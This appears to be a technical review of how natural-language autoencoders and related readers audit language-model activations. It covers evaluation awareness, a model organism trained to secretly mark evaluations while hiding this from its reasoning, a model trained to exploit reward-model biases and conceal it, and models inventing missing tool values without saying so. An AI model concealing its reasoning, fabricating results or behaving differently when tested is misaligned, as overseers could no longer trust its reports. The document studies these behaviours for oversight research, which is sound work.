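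The ordinary transcripts are much better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the 97% agreement between the grader and the researchers. If 3% of ordinary explanations produced false alarms, the rule would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. It flagged only 4% of those from Claude Code, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per explanation.

The errors probably aren't independent, though, because explanations from one transcript share a subject. Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. The explanations may have correctly reflected this topic without the model suspecting that it was being tested. An auditor could check for this with a larger set of real conversations about benchmarks, exams and safety testing.

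### Stated awareness that the explanations missed

The rule also misses some awareness. The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the NLA-measured rate was lower than the written rate. This is partly because token positions were sampled at random, and the statement of suspicion took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long. If the statement fills 30 of 3,000 tokens, 50 random positions have about a 40% chance of including any of it.

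But sampling can't fully account for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no mention of awareness even in the explanations of tokens next to the statement. Either the activations at those tokens did not carry the suspicion at the layer the NLA reads, or the verbalizer left it out. The lack of any mention is therefore not good evidence that the model suspected nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. A rate of 20% on an evaluation doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

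### Corroborating claims about processing

Claims about the model's processing can get stronger support. In one case, a tool was rigged to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported 491. According to the explanations, the model had worked out its answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this account. The graph also showed the model attending to the tool's output, but less strongly. The graph is independent evidence because it uses SAE features, not the verbalizer's text.

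Šekrst and Geld credit this check, but they treat any attribution graph as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Here, a researcher could suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and see whether the model reports 492. A successful intervention would support the account of where the answer came from, but not a claim that the model intended to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also intervened on something closer to a belief. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the edit to steer the model, as they had with the carrot couplet. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did.

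The edit included no particular number, so it is unlikely to have worked just by making certain words more probable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

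### A belief about testing, or recognition of artificial text?

Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the evidence on evaluation awareness. They agree that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use. But a state that encodes whether a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark would respond to all three manipulations the same way as a belief about being tested.

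The objection is strongest for the rewritten prompts. In the GPQA example, the rewrite removed the lettered options and added a plausible reason for asking, so it changed both the format and the apparent purpose. The comparison with ordinary use has the same weakness, because benchmark questions differ from everyday requests in many ways. The objection is weaker for steering, since the prompts stay the same, but the steering vector may change how strongly the model represents the topic of testing without changing what it believes about its own situation.

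Another possibility is text inversion, where the verbalizer could recover enough of the text to recognise the test and then attribute that recognition to the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it sees only one activation, but the manipulations don't test this.

Because the rate changed with the conditions, the manipulations rule out the possibility that the verbalizer mentions tests equally often whatever the activation contains. They therefore support a claim such as "the activations carry more test-related information in some conditions than in others". To support a claim about belief, a study would also have to vary the format and the evidence of a test separately, for example by putting an exam-style question in a setting that is clearly real.

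Anthropic has continued to use NLAs to look for individual cases. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Humans reviewed groups of its findings. In one simulated conversation, the model supported an emotionally dependent user over many months. Explanations at several tokens described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test. This gives the explanations some support, but it doesn't show that the model had the same suspicion earlier.

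### A model organism with a visible marker

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that write the section sign (§) in an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answers but not to mention evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. Researchers can then tell from each answer whether the model signalled an evaluation, without relying on it to say so in words.

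The sign does not depend on question format alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it appeared in 99.7% of answers when the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family. Adding a statement that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced this to 0.1% on the same questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a statement that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. Šekrst and Geld's objection calls for this kind of comparison, though the model may simply be following what the system prompt tells it.

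Without such statements, the sign mostly tracks whether a question looks like a test item. It had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test-like questions, but −0.09 with remarks about the user's intention to test. In simulated corporate scenarios that include blackmail, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers, even when the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, so it can't be used to label suspicion in scenarios like the one about Kyle.

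Donnelly and colleagues tested whether three kinds of reader could predict the sign from activations. They built all three on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The first was a set of linear probes, and the second was the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation pushes the model towards. They used the lens to compare words about testing with words about real use. The third was an activation oracle, which they used to classify whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives the AUROC of each reader's best version just before the model began reasoning, where 0.5 is chance.

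| Reader | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two add hints that the model is being tested to harmful requests or tasks. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. No reader did clearly better than chance on Triggers.

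Choosing the best version also raises the medians. When the researchers switched off the oracle's special training and again chose the best of its 18 versions, the median was 0.580, so the training added at most 0.052. As a control for the probes, they tested twelve directions unrelated to evaluation. The 95th percentile of these directions had a median of 0.692, higher than the best real probe's.

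Timing may explain some of the errors. The readers had to predict a sign that appeared only in the final answer, and the model might not have recognised the evaluation until partway through its reasoning. However, activations from later in the reasoning did not generally give better predictions.

These results cover one model organism, and Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA on it. None of Anthropic's four released NLAs was trained for Qwen3.5-27B, so a direct test would require training one. That test could keep each MMLU question the same, change only the statement about evaluation, and check whether the explanations change along with the sign.

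## Qwen3-8B: audits with known answers about knowledge, hints and fabrication

An audit can have a known answer without a specially trained model, because the answer may already be on record or the researcher may be able to get it by rerunning the model under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing used both approaches to build three tests for Qwen3-8B, then compared several versions of the NLA recipe. They trained most versions three times with different random seeds, which shows how much the scores vary between training runs.

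### Where the right answers come from

The first test looks for latent knowledge, meaning what the model has picked up about a text but does not report well when asked. It uses 901 blog posts, 996 prose excerpts from 1700 to 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine first languages. The recorded answer is the blogger's age group, the period of the prose or the essayist's first language. Bazzani and Mossing removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. The NLA explained activations at four to eight random positions in each text, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answer the explanations pointed to. Random guessing would be right a third of the time for age and period, and a ninth for first language.

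To see whether Qwen already reports this knowledge, Bazzani and Mossing asked it to guess each attribute using 32 prompt wordings, once from the text and once from the explanations. It did better with the explanations under most wordings. Some of this advantage may come from two differences between the conditions. For a blog post, Qwen received 64 explanations, eight at each of eight positions. The verbalizer had also learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on writers in ways that Qwen would not.

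The test does not carry over to Claude Opus 4.8. It requires a model whose answers leave out information that its activations contain. If a model can already infer a writer's first language from the text, an explanation of its activations can add little.

The second test asks whether a misleading hint changed Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen answers each question five times with the hint and five times without it. The hint influenced the answer if Qwen picks the hinted wrong option with the hint but answers correctly without it, and did not if Qwen picks the same wrong option either way. There are 438 questions of each kind, and Qwen gives the hinted wrong answer in both, so its answer to the hinted question doesn't distinguish them. Opus reads one explanation, taken at a symbol in the hint, and estimates the probability that the hint mattered. The score is the AUROC of these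 estimates.

This score needs careful interpretation because the two groups also differ in whether Qwen can answer the question unaided. Bazzani and Mossing matched the groups on difficulty, but they could not remove this difference because it defines the groups. An explanation suggesting that Qwen had recognised the right answer could help the judge without mentioning the hint. The judge also receives 48 other explanations with their correct labels, so it can learn any regular difference between the groups. A good score would therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that they state what the hint did.

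In the third test, Qwen has to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status, but some of the information it needs is missing, for example because a tool is broken. Bazzani and Mossing built 62 such tasks and kept only the cases where Qwen reliably invented the missing value without saying so. They averaged the activations around the invented value, generated 48 explanations of the average, and counted how many clearly indicated fabrication. For transcripts with no fabrication, the false-positive rate was about 1%.

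If an auditor flagged a transcript after a single positive explanation, false alarms would accumulate, as they do under the any-of-50 rule for evaluation awareness. With 48 independent explanations per transcript, the auditor would falsely flag 38% of transcripts. The share of positive explanations is a safer measure, but the results still varied so much between training seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLA versions.

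### Rewarding accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing also tried adding an accuracy check to the NLA reward at the end of training. They took NLAs that had completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with the reward

$$r'(h,z) = r(h,z) + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction reward and $s$ is an accuracy score from 1 to 9, given by Opus 4.8. They set $\beta$ to 0.0213, so a score of 9 adds 0.0213, a score of 1 subtracts the same amount and a score of 5 changes nothing. At this setting, the accuracy term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. They phased it in over the first 25 steps, so it had its full effect only for the last 25.

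The judge received the source text and four continuations sampled from that point, so it could check predictions as well as descriptions. It was instructed to give the most credit to specific, correct claims, penalise errors heavily, and give almost no credit to claims that were true but vague.

This extra training made claims about the text more accurate. But Opus 4.8 also graded the final accuracy, so the verbalizer may partly have learned to make claims that Opus 4.8 accepts. Having a different judge grade the claims could test this.

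The explanations also became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations. To measure this, Bazzani and Mossing added a direction representing a concept to Qwen's activations while it read unrelated web documents, then checked whether the explanations mentioned the concept. They started with 58 concepts but excluded xylophones because that direction did not make Qwen talk about xylophones.

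The verbalizer may have lost sensitivity because it learned to avoid anything that the text does not support. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so the accuracy judge would probably treat a mention of it as an invention. The sampled continuations partly protect correct predictions, like the rabbit in the carrot couplet, but they would not protect a true claim about a suspicion that the model never writes down. The judge is instructed to ignore claims it can't check, but also to give the lowest score to explanations that are mostly uncheckable. An auditor looking for unspoken beliefs could therefore end up with a more accurate but less useful verbalizer.

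### More accurate because they say less

In an earlier experiment, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. False claims became less common, but apparently because the explanations had become vaguer and more hedged.

One source text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrote about a student organisation at UC Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with penalties throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". This description avoids naming the wrong university, but it would also fit many other texts.

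Hit rate can therefore rise without the reader learning anything new. Suppose an explanation contains ten claims, of which four are true. If the verbalizer drops five of the false claims, the hit rate doubles from 40% to 80%, but the four true claims are the same. Replacing "UC Berkeley" with "a university" raises the hit rate further by turning a false claim into a true but less specific one. An audit that compares two verbalizers should also report how many true claims each one makes and how specific they are.

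This problem led Bazzani and Mossing to limit the accuracy reward to the last 50 steps. The resulting explanations were still slightly vaguer than before the extra training, scoring 3.6 compared with 3.2 on a vagueness scale judged by Opus.

Methods for making ordinary chatbot answers more factual have had similar problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five of them. One method shortened answers to a single word, even when the prompt called for a long response. A model released with another method declined to answer most questions on a factual quiz, and its score rose because the metric excluded refusals.

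A reward can also penalise omissions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation. Part of its reward compares the names and numbers in the reconstruction with those in the source:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the reconstruction's names and numbers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the source's names and numbers that the reconstruction recovers. If the source has five and the reconstruction gives three, two of them correct, then $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 2/5 and the score is 0.50. If the reconstruction gives only one, and it is correct, then $P$ is 1 but $R$ is 1/5, and the score is 0.33.

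The full reward also includes questions about the text's gist and details. For Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of training raised the gist score from 0.415 to 0.593 and the detail score from 0.500 to 0.624, but the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The method aims to recover the text, so it would not help an auditor find beliefs that the text does not contain. Flow-NLA reduced false claims without using a judge's verdicts as a reward, although most of its claims were still false.

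### Averaging activations over a window

To handle long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations in a window and explaining the average. On the taboo models, the secret word appeared less and less in the explanations as the window grew. On the fabrication test, the NLA found more fabrications with wider windows, until the window became longer than the invented value.

A simplified calculation can explain both results. Suppose a signal has the same strength $a$ at $m$ neighbouring positions and is absent elsewhere, while each position also has unrelated variation of size $\sigma$. If a window of $w$ positions includes as much of the signal as it can, the ratio of signal to noise in the average is

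$$\frac{a}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\min(w,m)}{\sqrt{w}}$$

If a fabricated value spans 16 tokens, this ratio is twice as high with a window of four as with one token, and four times as high with a window of 16. With a window of 64, it falls back to twice as high, because most of the window lies outside the value. For a secret word that appears at only one position, a window of four halves the ratio. These numbers are only a guide, because real activations are not independent, but the best window depends on how many tokens the content covers. An auditor usually won't know this in advance and would need to try several widths.

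Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations without averaging them. This NLA was better at identifying historical periods, but showed no clear difference on the other tests apart from a weaker start on the taboo models. Its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. Much of the NLA's reconstruction score could therefore be obtained from text that an auditor could already read.

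### Abilities that decline as reconstruction improves

Scores on every test improved early in training. After that, some kept improving while others levelled off or declined, even though reconstruction was still getting better. FVE alone is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. An auditor looking for secret words may need a different checkpoint from an auditor looking for the influence of hints.

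Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on many tasks, especially ones that resemble real audits and have known answers. One of their additional tests shows how hard this is. Opus judges whether an explanation contains a plausible account of how Qwen solved a maths problem, and the NLA gets credit if any of its five explanations does. Opus is given the problem and the correct answer, but not the method Qwen used.

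### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

The hint test covers one kind of influence, which the researchers planted themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study causes that nobody planted. Their system, Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits (CHIVE), finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts. An investigating model then edits the prompts and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

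In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave 9 as the upper limit. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only one of 30 responses was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

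Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some versions, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

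| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. With Opus as the predictor, changing the number of requests or token positions made no clear difference. The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, where Karvonen and colleagues used an NLA that Bazzani had trained.

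The explanations did affect the predictor's answers. When Opus changed its answer after using the NLA, it moved towards "no effect" more than four-fifths of the time. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

In one useful case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The explanations never mentioned this limitation. The predictor correctly inferred that requiring natural-language replies would not change the recommendation.

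In another case, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. This led the predictor to conclude that changing the default would have no effect, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

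Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools fail here because their output rarely connects a cause with its effect. Among the 479 true claims they examined, the NLA's output made the causal link explicit for only three. The output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. The activations may not contain the causal link, or the tools may fail to express it. Better prompting of the tools might help.

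This also helps to explain why the same tools do well on taboo models. A secret word is easy to notice because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which of its many details mattered.

The result does not rule out finding unspoken beliefs with these tools, because most of the behaviours were fairly simple and the predictors could not intervene on the model. But a claim about belief often implies a claim about cause. If an explanation indicates that a model thought bypassing a permission was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such causal claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They also recommend reporting what a reader could have learned from the transcript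 alone.

They applied a similar comparison to Anthropic's NLA case studies. Given only a description of the case where Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged tool result, two older Claude models each named the published cause as their first guess in all ten attempts. For the unexpected switches into Russian and other languages, one model included the cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The NLA may still have helped the original researchers, but these cases are weak evidence that it finds causes an auditor would not think of.

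CHIVE data may be more useful for training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used it to help train an "observer" role in Qwen3.6-27B. The observer reads the transcript and shares the audited model's weights. It had an average AUROC of 0.907 across the paper's oversight tests, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.70, which suggests that sharing weights helped. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, so the advantage may depend on the model, the task or the training method.

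## Kinds of false claims, and why the audits report different error rates

The audits found nine kinds of failure, and no single reference exposes all of them.

### Errors that the source text exposes

Many false claims get the theme right but a detail wrong. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, an explanation wrongly named the Joseon annals. Checking the claim against the source text reveals this error, but checks that use SAE features or the reconstructor can miss it because the title fits the subject.

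Invented quotations are easier to catch, because a program can search the text for the quoted words. Explanations for the couplet about a carrot included the quotation "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. But an exact search also rejects quotations that are nearly right. In an example from Bazzani and Mossing, the source text reads that a language program "would like to raise awareness of" something, and the explanation has "We hope this event raises awareness of". The quotation is inaccurate but conveys the text's purpose and almost its exact ending.

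An explanation can also contain conflicting versions of one fact. In the audit by Lek and colleagues, an NLA gave three different real names for Jonn Hart. A reader can tell from the explanation alone that at least two are wrong, but needs the source text to tell that all three are. A judge that scores claims separately would count three failures, although the verbalizer was missing only one fact.

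### Errors that need another reference

The text up to the activation isn't enough to check a claim about what comes next. One explanation of the carrot couplet suggested the ending "For that is the habit of a rabbit", but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Sampled continuations, like the four Bazzani and Mossing gave their judge, help the judge catch predictions the model would never fulfil, but they can also lead the judge to reject reasonable ones. If the model would produce a certain continuation 20% of the time, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of the four samples will contain it.

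Claims that come from the verbalizer's own knowledge are harder to detect because they may be true. Li and colleagues exposed such claims by teaching the verbalizer, but not the audited model, invented facts. A check against the source text would miss these claims whenever they happened to fit the text.

Li and colleagues found that one possible remedy, using a verbalizer from another model family with different knowledge, worked badly. When Ministral replaced Llama as the verbalizer for Llama's activations, accuracy on national currencies fell from 79% to 0%, and Ministral's accuracy was no more than 20% in any of the other five categories.

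Activation oracles can also base their answers on the question instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a request concerning electronic locks. The oracle explained that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Simple rewordings of such questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An auditor can tell from the source text that an answer is irrelevant, but not why the model responded as it did. Asking the same question about an unrelated activation would show whether the oracle's answer depends on the activation.

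Private wording, such as "market" for a forest in the synthetic stories of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looks like an ordinary error to a judge who has the source text. Paraphrasing doesn't remove it, but replacing the reconstructor exposes it. Dingeto found that reconstruction scores on ordinarily trained models fell by 0.17 to 0.38 with an independent reconstructor. The pattern persisted when that reconstructor had learned from sentences with different phrasing and a different order of facts.

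In Denamganaï's test of the released Qwen NLA, most paraphrases barely changed the reconstruction, but 5% moved it more than a quarter of the way to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Reading the paraphrases did not reveal which ones would do this.

### Failures without a false statement

Some statements are too vague to be false. For a list of music genres, one of Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizers produced "Music listing involving release or artist context", which would probably pass a check against the source text. A mismatched control reveals the vagueness, because the description would fit many other texts about music. Asking a reader to answer a specific question from the explanation also reveals it.

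Omission is the hardest failure to measure because every statement in the explanation may be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about these biases. Explanations from an NLA trained on activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual biases but not what connected them. The auditors could recognise the omission only because they knew what the model had learned.

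A probe can also reveal an omission, but only for a property that someone has thought to test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons an explanation might omit something: the activation doesn't contain it, training doesn't reward mentioning it, or the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report it. They suspect that Qwen3-8B's activations contain little about a blogger's age, because changes to the NLA recipe did not improve the score for age. Scores for the historical period of a text fell late in training even as reconstruction improved, so reconstruction may not have depended on that information.

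Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might clear a model because its explanations contain nothing incriminating. The Haiku 3.5 result is a reason not to, because an auditor who read only the later layer would have missed the connection between the biases.

### The audits side by side

| Audit | Model read | Texts and positions | Judge or scorer | Reference | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
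| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary documents, near the end | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Source text | Checkable claims at each level | 64% of themes, 28% of entities and 24% of details supported |
| Lek and colleagues | Four open models | Short texts, last token | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Source text | Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims | 7.4% to 23.7% supported |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 web texts, last token | Claude Opus 4.8 | Source text | Claims the judge could settle | 7.6% plausible, with partial credit |
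| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 documents, one random position each | Claude Opus 4.8 | Source text | Text claims judged correct or incorrect | Accuracy rose after 50 steps of accuracy reward |
| Dingeto | Qwen2.5-7B | Web text | The NLA's reconstructor | Activation | 1,517 specific claims | 2.1% grounded |
| Denamganaï | Qwen2.5-7B | Chats, near the end | The NLA's reconstructor | Activation | Comparisons with rivals that change one claim | Original won 60.2% |
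| Torrielli and colleagues | Four open models | Attacked and deceptive transcripts, every position | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None (explanation only) | All 4.7 million explanations | 1% to 86% on-task |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Simple facts, all positions | Text matching | Known answers | All questions | 64% correct, the same as without activations |

Only the first four rows measure whether claims about the source text are true. Dingeto's 2.1% and Denamganaï's 60.2% describe what the reconstructor responds to. The figure from Torrielli and colleagues measures whether an explanation mentions the threat, even if what it says about the threat is false.

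### How the counting rule changes the hit rate

Suppose an explanation contains ten claims. The source text supports three, contradicts two and doesn't settle the other five. The same explanation has a hit rate of 3/5, or 60%, if the auditor skips the unsettled claims, and 3/10, or 30%, if the auditor counts them as failures.

Lek and colleagues counted unsupported claims as failures but left out predictions and claims about hidden computation. Bazzani and Mossing left out predictions and uncheckable claims, and Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip any claim whose truth it couldn't determine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted only checkable claims.

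The rates also depend on whether an audit gives partial credit. If one of the two contradicted claims in the example earns half a point for being roughly right, the rates rise from 60% to 70% and from 30% to 35%.

The rate also depends on how the judge splits sentences into claims. One of Bazzani and Mossing's explanations attributed a Korean-language event at Cornell to a student organisation at UC Berkeley. If the judge treats this as a single claim, it is false and the hit rate is 0%. If the judge separates the language, the organiser and the university, one of the three claims is correct. Zhang and Turner suggested one or two claims per sentence, whereas Lek and colleagues asked for the smallest separate claims.

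Audits can also report different error rates because they average differently. If one explanation makes a single claim, which is true, and another makes nine claims, one of them true, then 20% of the pooled claims are true (2/10), but averaging each explanation's share of true claims gives 56%. Lek and colleagues weight their twelve classification tasks equally, so a task with few claims counts as much as one with many.

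These rules can't fully explain why Opus 4.6's themes score 64% while some results for all claims are below 10%. Zhang and Turner skipped unsettled claims and gave partial credit, both of which would usually raise the rate, but their rate was only 7.6%. Lek and colleagues used a stricter rule and found almost the same rate, 7.4%, for the released Qwen NLA.

Part of the gap comes from comparing the error rate for themes with the error rate for all claims. In the Opus 4.6 explanations, the error rates for entities and details were 28% and 24%, much closer to the 23.7% that Lek and colleagues found for Gemma-3-27B. If the open models' explanations consist mostly of specific claims, these rates are fairer to compare.

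The rates also depend on the model and the NLA. Lek and colleagues applied the same judge and rules to all four released NLAs, and the hit rate for Gemma-3-27B was about three times that for Qwen. Their retrained NLA for Qwen had a hit rate of 16.3%, more than twice that of the released one, so the difference isn't due to the audited model alone. The available results don't show how much each cause contributes to the gap between Opus 4.6 and the open models.

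### Why the trends over training differ

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. But Lek and colleagues, and also Zhang and Turner, found that accuracy got worse when they retrained NLAs with versions of the same recipe.

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Zhang and Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited models | Claude | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
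| Training text | About 95% pretraining-like, the rest Claude transcripts | Web documents | 20,000 web documents |
| Writer of the warm-start summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude |
| Maximum explanation length | About 500 tokens | 150 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Measure | Verifiably false claims | Contradicted and unsupported claims | Average plausibility of claims |
| Trend | Roughly flat | More failed claims | Plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% |

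Any of these differences might matter. A larger model may give its verbalizer more accurate information, and a longer explanation may leave more room for true claims alongside the false ones that help reconstruction. The rewards also differed. The Claude NLAs used the logarithm of the reconstruction error, while Lek and colleagues used the squared error itself.

The choice of measure alone could also produce different trends from the same explanations. Suppose that after the warm start, four of ten claims are supported, four are contradicted and two are unsettled. At the end of training, two are supported, four are contradicted and four are unsettled. The share of contradicted claims stays at 40%. The error rate rises from 60% to 80% if unsettled claims count as failures, and the hit rate falls from 50% to 33% if they are excluded.

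It is unknown whether this happened in the actual audits. The effect may be small for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues because they extracted only checkable claims. Scoring the same checkpoints under all three rules would separate the effect of the counting rule from the effect of training.

Reported trends also depend on which checkpoints a study measures. In Bazzani and Mossing's study, test scores changed most in the first 100 steps, so two studies with identical training could report different trends if they started measuring at different points.

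### Deleting, flipping and ranking single claims

Deleting a claim tests whether the reconstructor uses it at all, but this test can miss a true claim that the explanation makes twice. Flipping replaces the claim with a false one in the same place in the sentence, which tests whether the claim's particular content matters. The result depends on which false claim the editor chooses. In experiments on Pythia-160M, Dingeto chose the false words that kept the reconstruction score highest, which removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim.

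Rival descriptions are made with much the same kind of edit as flipping but scored differently. The original description wins if its reconstruction is even slightly closer to the activation than the rival's, with no threshold like Dingeto's. This is one reason why Denamganaï's 60.2% can't be compared directly with Dingeto's 2.1%. Making more of the rival's claims false didn't clearly make the original win more often. It won between 56% and 64% of comparisons whether the rival changed one, two or four claims.

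All three tests measure only the reconstructor's response, so an auditor still needs the source text, a probe or a planted fact to judge whether a claim is true.

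## A worked audit, from sampling to corrected scores

The audit below checks one set of explanations against the source text, SAE features and probes. Outsiders can run it because the model, the NLA and the SAE are all public. **All numbers in the worked example are invented** to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Fixing the question and the layer

The auditor should write down the question and the denominators before generating any explanations, because the choice of denominator alone can double a hit rate. In this example, the auditor wants to know, for English web documents and chats, what share of the NLA's checkable claims the source text supports and what share of the active SAE features the NLA's explanations mention.

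The NLA and the SAE also have to read the same layer. kitft's *NLA Models*, which hosts the released NLAs, lists layer 53 for Llama-3.3-70B, 41 for Gemma-3-27B, 32 for Gemma-3-12B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, so both Gemma NLAs have a match. For Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reads layer 50, three layers before the NLA. A feature missing at layer 50 might only mean that the model computed the content between layers 50 and 53.

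The example uses Gemma-3-27B at layer 41. Libraries differ in whether they count the embedding as a layer, so it's worth confirming that both tools receive the same vector. If the SAE reconstructs the vector much worse than its documentation reports, the layer is probably wrong.

### Drawing documents, positions and samples

The auditor draws 200 documents at random, avoiding any that the verbalizer may have trained on. The model card for the Qwen verbalizer, also from kitft, lists two public datasets, WildChat and Ultra-FineWeb, so documents from other sources are safer.

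In each document, the auditor picks three positions at random: one content word, one function word such as "of", and one punctuation mark or space. Sampling by type guarantees enough of each, which matters because activations at punctuation are harder to reconstruct. Using a ranker to find on-task positions would not give a fair error rate. Skipping the first 50 tokens also makes sense, because there is little earlier text that a claim could correctly describe.

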